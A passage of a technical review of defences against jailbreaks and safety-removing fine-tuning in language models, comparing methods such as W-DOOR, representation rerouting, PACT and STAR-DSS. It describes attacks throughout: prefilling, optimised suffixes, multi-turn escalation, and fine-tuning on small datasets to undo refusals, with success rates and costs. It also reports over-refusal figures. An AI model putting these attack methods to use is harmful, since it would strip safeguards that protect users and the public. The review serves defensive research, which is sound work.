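Refusal training alone and DOOR differ only in the NPO penalty, so comparing them shows the penalty's effect. The penalty added little against prefilling, because refusal training had already stopped most of the successful attacks. It helped more against optimised suffixes, cutting the remaining success rate by about a third on both models. It also cut the success rate of rewritten prompts by 30% on Llama-3-8B.

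These effects are much smaller than the fall from 68.6% to 4.4% on Vicuna-7B. The baselines probably explain much of the difference. In *Safe Unlearning*, the baseline without NPO learned to refuse only after the bare question. The baseline in the DOOR experiment also learned to refuse after harmful openings, and it started from a model with more safety training. A penalty on harmful answers may help mainly where the refusal training is shallow. *Safe Unlearning* also used five harmful answers per question, so its penalty covered more wordings.

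Zhao and colleagues also compared each trained model's next-token predictions with the original model's at each token position. NPO and DPO mostly changed the first few tokens, while training the model to refuse after a harmful opening also changed later ones. The penalty alone therefore seems to produce fairly shallow alignment, even though it covers the whole harmful answer.

The step from DOOR to W-DOOR is harder to interpret because it changes two things. It adds weights to the refusal tokens, and the paper's formula for W-DOOR also applies NPO to each harmful token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the whole answer. The change to NPO could have a large effect. Suppose training has made the first token of a harmful answer 10,000 times less likely and left the later ones unchanged. With the paper's setting of β = 0.5, NPO on the whole answer then pushes down every token with a weight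 of 0.02, while NPO on separate tokens still pushes down the later ones with a weight of 1.

Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR suppressed harmful tokens late in an answer much better than DOOR did. They credit the weights, which reduce training on unimportant refusal words that might also occur in harmful text. If the code follows the formulas, the token-level penalty is at least as likely an explanation. Resistance to prefilling hardly changed when they calculated the weights in other ways, which also suggests that the exact weights matter little.

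The researchers optimised the suffixes and rewritten prompts against the original model, then used the same ones on every model. An attacker who reran the search on a trained model would probably succeed more often.

### Over-refusal

On XSTest, which measures over-refusal, Llama-3-8B refused 40.9% of prompts before training, 39.6% after refusal training alone, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. For Gemma-2-2B the rates were 42.2%, 40.0%, 40.7% and 44.0%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that W-DOOR makes both models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

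Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Every reported rate matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, while some, such as 40.7%, are impossible with 350 or 250 prompts. On the full set, a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would have a refusal rate of 44.4%. If the researchers used all 450 prompts, W-DOOR's higher rate could reflect more refusals of harmful requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether over-refusal changed.

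General ability held up better. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 57.7% before training and 57.3% after W-DOOR. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 50.7% after W-DOOR and to 47.8% after DPO.

### Results on conversations

The multi-turn results come from about a hundred conversations per model. On Llama-3-8B, the rates correspond to 49 successful jailbreaks in 94 conversations before training, 48 after refusal training alone, 46 after DOOR and 42 after W-DOOR. DOOR, which adds the penalty to refusal training, allowed only two fewer than refusal training alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

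Gemma-2-2B's jailbreak success rates are consistent with a test of 101 conversations. Jailbreaks succeeded in 53 of them against DOOR and 51 against refusal training alone, so the penalty made things slightly worse. Only 35 succeeded against W-DOOR, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. W-DOOR's addition to DOOR can evidently help with conversations, but it helped much less on Llama-3-8B.

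On Gemma-2-2B, DPO was the worst of the trained models against prefilling but the second best against multi-turn attacks. This result doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that success under prefilling reliably indicates general robustness.

In this test, an automated attacker wrote the user's turns, starting with harmless-looking requests and making them gradually more harmful, and the original model wrote the replies. The researchers kept the conversations that ended in harmful output and gave the same ones to every trained model, which wrote only the last reply. The trained models had no chance to refuse earlier, and their context already contained several cooperative answers, which makes them look weaker than they would be in use. However, the attacker could not adapt to them, which makes them look stronger.

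The judge also applied a broader standard to conversations. A prefilling attack counted as a success if the answer broke a safety policy. A conversation also counted if the last reply indirectly helped the user's objective in any way, even if that reply was harmless by itself. W-DOOR's rates of 3.4% for prefilling and 44.7% for conversations are therefore not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare each rate with its own starting point. W-DOOR removed 94% of the successes under prefilling and 14% of those in conversations, which is still a large difference.

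Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of conversations and long contexts in the refusal training. That is plausible, since their examples were single requests of at most 512 tokens, including the answer. Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening teaches it to stop once harmful text has appeared, but in a conversation that escalates gradually, much of the earlier text may be harmless.

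They also report that W-DOOR became more robust as the number of turns increased, while the other methods generally became less robust. The evidence for this is limited because only 17 of the 94 Llama conversations had more than five turns.

### Changing internal states instead

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, had the best result on conversations. It trains a model so that its internal states on harmful text move away from their original values, rather than targeting output tokens. Those states influence all later tokens, so nobody has to choose which tokens to penalise.

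| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Rewritten prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

Representation rerouting let through 20 of the 94 conversational attacks, fewer than half as many as W-DOOR, but ten times as many prefilling attacks. This suggests that the two approaches protect against different kinds of attack. Rerouting may stop more of the conversational attacks because their harmful parts produce recognisable internal states even when the wording is new.

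The comparison is not controlled, however. Zhao and colleagues used the developers' released representation rerouting model, which had been trained on different data. The suffix and rewritten-prompt tests took their requests from HarmBench, and the training data resembled HarmBench, which gave the method an advantage on those tests. The harmless training examples also included XSTest, so the model's refusal rate on that test is uninformative. The conversations came from a different benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but other differences in the training data may have contributed to the result.

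Models with low attack success may also give less usable answers. Zhang and colleagues print several replies that models trained with this method gave to jailbreak prompts, and some consist of meaningless repeated fragments, which a judge would count as safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, representation rerouting did only slightly better than Safe Unlearning against mixed single-prompt jailbreaks, with attack success rates of 11.15% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 14.80% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

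### Attacks on the judgement of harm

Two studies from 2026 suggest why training aimed at the start of an answer has no effect on some attacks. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a separate training signal for each token without choosing any negative tokens. The model writes an answer to a request. A frozen copy of the model, given the same request plus an instruction to be safe, predicts the next token at every position of that answer, and training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

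The instruction matters a lot because it has to make the copy safer than the model it teaches. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and picked the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Across the three models they tested, a higher rate of these changes always went with less harmful answers after training.

On Qwen3-0.6B, the copy and the model differed most over the first ten tokens and much less after the thirtieth. The largest differences were on words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting that begins a structured document. The method therefore targets much the same tokens as a hand-made list of harmful openings. It balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on safe answers that the model had written beforehand, and Fu and colleagues report that this advantage persisted under jailbreaks adapted to the model. Because the training signal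 concentrates on openings, the method should help most against prefilling, and less consistently against attacks that change how the model interprets the request.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for the point at which reasoning models fail to refuse. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers measured how strongly each model's internal states pointed in directions associated with refusal. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models still partly resembled ordinary chat models from the same family, but the refusal signal dropped sharply at the first token they wrote. Most of their responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

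To counter the drop, Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token, placed between the request and the response, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares this method with STAR-1, which fine-tunes the whole model on 1,000 examples of safe reasoning.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Plain harmful requests | Optimised suffix | WildJailbreak prompts | Harmless requests refused |
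|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| One trained token | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 25.2% |

The trained token nearly eliminates harmful answers to plain requests, but about a quarter of the jailbreaks still work. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because jailbreak prompts change whether the model internally classifies the request as harmful before the response begins, so an intervention at the response's first token would come too late.

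This fits the finding that jailbreak prompts move a model's internal states into new clusters, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The artificial token has only 4,096 trainable numbers, so it may be too small a change to handle varied attacks. STAR-1, which trains the entire model, stopped most of the attacks but also refused a quarter of the harmless requests.

If the explanation is right, it is a particular problem for penalties that depend on context. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless would keep the model from applying what it learned, and extending the penalty to that context would make the model refuse more requests that really are harmless.

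### How well current models hold up

Adversarial tests are now a routine part of evaluating much larger models. On December 1, 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which covers 56 models. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The score rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. Because the index includes both attacks and plain requests, a high overall score does not by itself show that a model keeps refusing under attack.

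The index tests fairly clear refusals, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out cases that call for judgement, such as manipulation. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score can therefore reflect filters around the model as well as its training.

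Other recent tests show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that one attempt at a single-turn or multi-turn jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon.

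The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model reliably. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

Even prefilling, the attack that refusal training reduces most in small models, still works on at least one recent large model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer.

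## Does the suppression survive later fine-tuning?

The suppression usually doesn't survive later fine-tuning unless that training is designed to preserve it. In one test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. Fine-tuning with a loss that limits changes to certain token probabilities prevents much of this damage, even when the new data contains harmful answers. This can protect a model that a company fine-tunes on customers' data, but not one whose weights are public, because anyone can train that model with an ordinary loss.

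### Why harmless data can undo it

Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy on the new examples. If these include no harmful requests, the loss does not depend on whether the model would answer one with "Sorry" or "Sure". Training can still make "Sure" more likely, because every new example teaches the model to comply and the updated parameters also affect its responses to harmful requests.

Fine-tuning can make "Sure" more likely than "Sorry" without lowering the logit of "Sorry". Suppose a safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95, "Sure" 0.02 and everything else 0.03. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" by 4 and changes nothing else, "Sure" rises to 0.53 and "Sorry" falls to 0.46. Fine-tuning on harmful answers works faster, because cross-entropy pushes a target token's logit up harder the more earlier training suppressed that token.

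In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test with 100 harmless examples and only 25 updates. Extra safety training beforehand gave limited protection. A version of the model trained on about 10,000 refusals still went from 0% to 59.6%. The researchers also converted the model's intermediate states into token scores. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose higher.

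However, the training was harsh enough to cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues also argue that the final layer causes the loss of refusal. Their evidence is that copying this layer's state from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage arose.

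Qi and colleagues suggest a reason harmless data affects refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many task datasets start immediately. The first tokens therefore get large gradients, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals. The timing fits this explanation. When they fine-tuned the model on dialogue summaries, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates, and only to 25.5% after more than 600.

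This early damage is hard to reconcile with the law derived in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), in which damage grows with the fourth power of training time and so starts slowly before accelerating. The law may apply mainly when the first training updates avoid the parameters that matter for safety.

The variety of the original refusals also affects how long the safety training lasts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* compares four sets of safety data, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, safety learned from the narrower sets disappeared faster, even when the later data was harmless. The safety learned from DeRTa's use of "sorry" at every position might therefore disappear quickly, but the paper did not test this.

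The most direct evidence on losses that make answers less likely comes from attempts to make models forget facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five such methods, including gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, and found that fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples restored the knowledge in most of the models. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut a Yi-6B model's test score from 78.90 to zero, and retraining returned it to 78.21. The losses had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

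### Limiting change at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning loss that slows the learning of any token whose probability has already risen a lot:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log[ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ] )

Here yₜ is a token of the new training answer, and p₀ is its probability under the aligned model before fine-tuning. The gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ )

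This is NPO's weight with p and p₀ swapped, so it shrinks as a token becomes more likely. It starts at 1, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. For a token that has become 100 times more likely, these settings give weights of 0.18, 0.0002 and 0.77. Because the weight never becomes negative, the loss can slow the rise in a harmful token's probability but cannot reverse it.

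At the start, every weight is 1, so a few full-sized updates could do damage before the limit takes effect. To prevent this, the researchers increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table separates this warm-up from the loss.

| Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
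|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The constrained loss is essential when the fine-tuning data is harmful, and it works best with the warm-up. On the two harmless datasets, the warm-up does almost as well by itself as the combination, so a provider worried only about harmless data could start with the warm-up alone.

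The larger β on early tokens also matters. With β at 0.1 on every token, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers raised attack success to 86.2%. With β at 2 on every token, attack success stayed at 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn new tasks. Its accuracy after training on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 2.1%, compared with 37.4% for the chosen settings and 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

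Protecting the first five tokens still leaves a model exposed to training answers that open with a refusal and become harmful later. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on such answers. After training with the constrained loss, only 5.8% of the model's answers to HEx-PHI requests were safe, compared with 4.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that a token's position is a poor guide to its risk. Leaving the first five tokens out of the loss improved safety but hurt task performance, and some later tokens also moved the model towards harmful behaviour. Their method instead leaves out tokens that get a much higher probability from a model trained on harmful data than from one trained on the task.

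### PACT

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose tokens by their role in refusals. Their method, PACT, has the aligned model answer harmful questions safely, then compares its predictions with the base model's at every position of those answers. With b for the base model's probabilities, the score of token v is

d(v) = average of [ p₀(v) − b(v) ]

The 50 highest-scoring tokens become the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "cannot" and "provide", but also "I", "or" and a comma. Unlike negative tokens, these are tokens to preserve. Raising the logits of all 50 by 5 in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the logits of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The test doesn't show whether the resulting answers were still readable.

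During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

q₀(v) = d(v) p₀(v) / Σᵤ d(u) p₀(u)

penalty = 3 · Σᵥ q₀(v) log( q₀(v) / q(v) )

Both sums run over the safety tokens, and q is the distribution over those tokens in the model being trained. The method averages the penalty over the positions of the training answer.

The penalty probably doesn't hold the safety tokens' total probability in place. If q is rescaled to add up to one, as q₀ is, the penalty depends only on the proportions among the safety tokens. For example, if "I" falls from 0.80 to 0.08 and "but" from 0.10 to 0.01, with the rest going to "Sure", the proportions and the penalty stay the same. Without rescaling, the loss would favour safety tokens over the correct next token by three to one even in a mathematics answer, which would be hard to reconcile with PACT's good task results. PACT presumably works less directly,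 by limiting changes to the internal states that produce refusals.

The aligned model is also unreliable partway through a harmful answer, because shallow alignment leaves it likely to continue. PACT therefore runs it a second time on only the answer so far, without the user's request, and mixes the two sets of logits. The weight on the second set depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the safety tokens. A logistic function with an input between −1 and 1 produces this weight, so it starts between 0.27 and 0.73 for any text. The weight fades later in the answer.

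Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks, using 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones for each. The table shows the range of attack success across the tasks on two sets of harmful requests.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.60% | 7.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.25–92.65% | 94.50–95.00% |
| Qi and colleagues' constrained loss | 10.92–16.93% | 45.50–80.00% |
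| PACT | 5.75–9.27% | 13.50–29.50% |

PACT prevented most of the damage. It also preserved the benefit of fine-tuning on GSM8K, where accuracy was 80.89%, compared with 81.65% for ordinary fine-tuning and 55.95% for the constrained loss. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

An ablation on news classification, one of the tasks, shows which parts of the method matter. Each row adds one component to the row above.

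| Penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 36.74% | 73.00% |
| Safety tokens only | 25.88% | 69.00% |
| Tokens weighted by d(v) | 18.85% | 51.50% |
| Reference without the request mixed in | 6.71% | 10.50% |
| Mixing fades later in the answer | 5.75% | 13.50% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowers attack success on HarmBench by only 4 points, while using the better reference lowers it by 41. Wang and colleagues did not test that reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so the ablation doesn't establish that PACT works because it concentrates on a few tokens.

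PACT kept attack success low in a test where harmful training answers began with a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was 3.83% on StrongREJECT and 5.50% on HarmBench, compared with 96.49% and 95.00% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Without the opening refusals, PACT's rates were 2.88% and 1.50%, so adding them helped the attack only slightly.

The results are less informative about fine-tuning on harmless data. When Wang and colleagues left out the harmful examples in the news task, ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the safety of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so there was little damage for PACT to prevent. They used LoRA, which did much less damage than full fine-tuning in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

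### Scoring each part of an answer

*Shape it Up!* takes its safety signal from outside the model. Its method, STAR-DSS, shows a safety classifier the request and the answer so far, and repeats this every five tokens. The classifier's probability that the text is safe becomes a score s for those five tokens, and the loss at each token is

s · [ −log p(yₜ) ] + 0.5 (1 − s) · KL( p ‖ p₀ )

When s is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. When s is 0, the training token has no effect and the model stays close to the aligned model's predictions. The model can therefore still learn something useful from the safe part of an answer that later turns harmful.

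The second term pulls the model's token probabilities towards those of the aligned model, whereas unlikelihood penalises the harmful token itself. If the aligned model would continue a harmful answer with a probability of 0.90, the term pulls the fine-tuned model towards 0.90 too. STAR-DSS can therefore inherit shallow alignment from its reference, the problem that PACT's second reference is meant to reduce.

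The main comparison used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and only harmful training examples. Filtering means discarding every example the same classifier flags as unsafe.

| Share of safe answers | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.45% | 90.19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% |
| Qi and colleagues' constrained loss | 35.76% | 51.54% |
| Filtering | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% |

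STAR-DSS nearly restores the original level of safety. The paper's headline improvement of 20.41% is the average relative gain over filtering, or 15.8 and 10.2 percentage points. The comparison may be unfair to the constrained loss because Qi and colleagues had chosen its settings for other models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gap on HEx-PHI was much smaller, with 86.67% safe answers for the constrained loss and 96.36% for STAR-DSS.

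With STAR-DSS, 78.18% of answers to HEx-PHI requests were still safe when the training answers opened with a refusal. The share of safe answers was slightly higher, at 75.45%, with Llama Guard 3 8B than with the original classifier, even though Llama Guard missed 18% of the harmful examples and the original missed 3%. A category of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise would be a more serious problem, because the method would train the model on those answers as usual.

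### Who controls the training

All three methods suit a fine-tuning service, where a customer supplies the data but the provider chooses the loss. They protect the provider's model against customers who upload harmful examples, deliberately or by mistake. A developer who fine-tunes an open model could also use them to avoid weakening it by accident.

A provider could instead repair the model afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. The repair mostly preserved general abilities, but the researchers did not report whether the model began to refuse harmless requests.

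The protection depends on the fine-tuning loss, so someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can use ordinary cross-entropy instead. Training the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. After Qi and colleagues had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on their safety recovery examples, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers still raised attack success to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the safety recovery training.

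If a model's weights are public, any protection would have to be built into them before release. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes this approach, changing only the provider's original safety training. In its tests on Llama-2-7B, with harmful data mixed into later fine-tuning, there was a trade-off and no single method was best.

Refusal training usually leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds. Another option is to remove the knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two. After 1,000 updates, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. But someone who already has the missing information can teach it to the model again.
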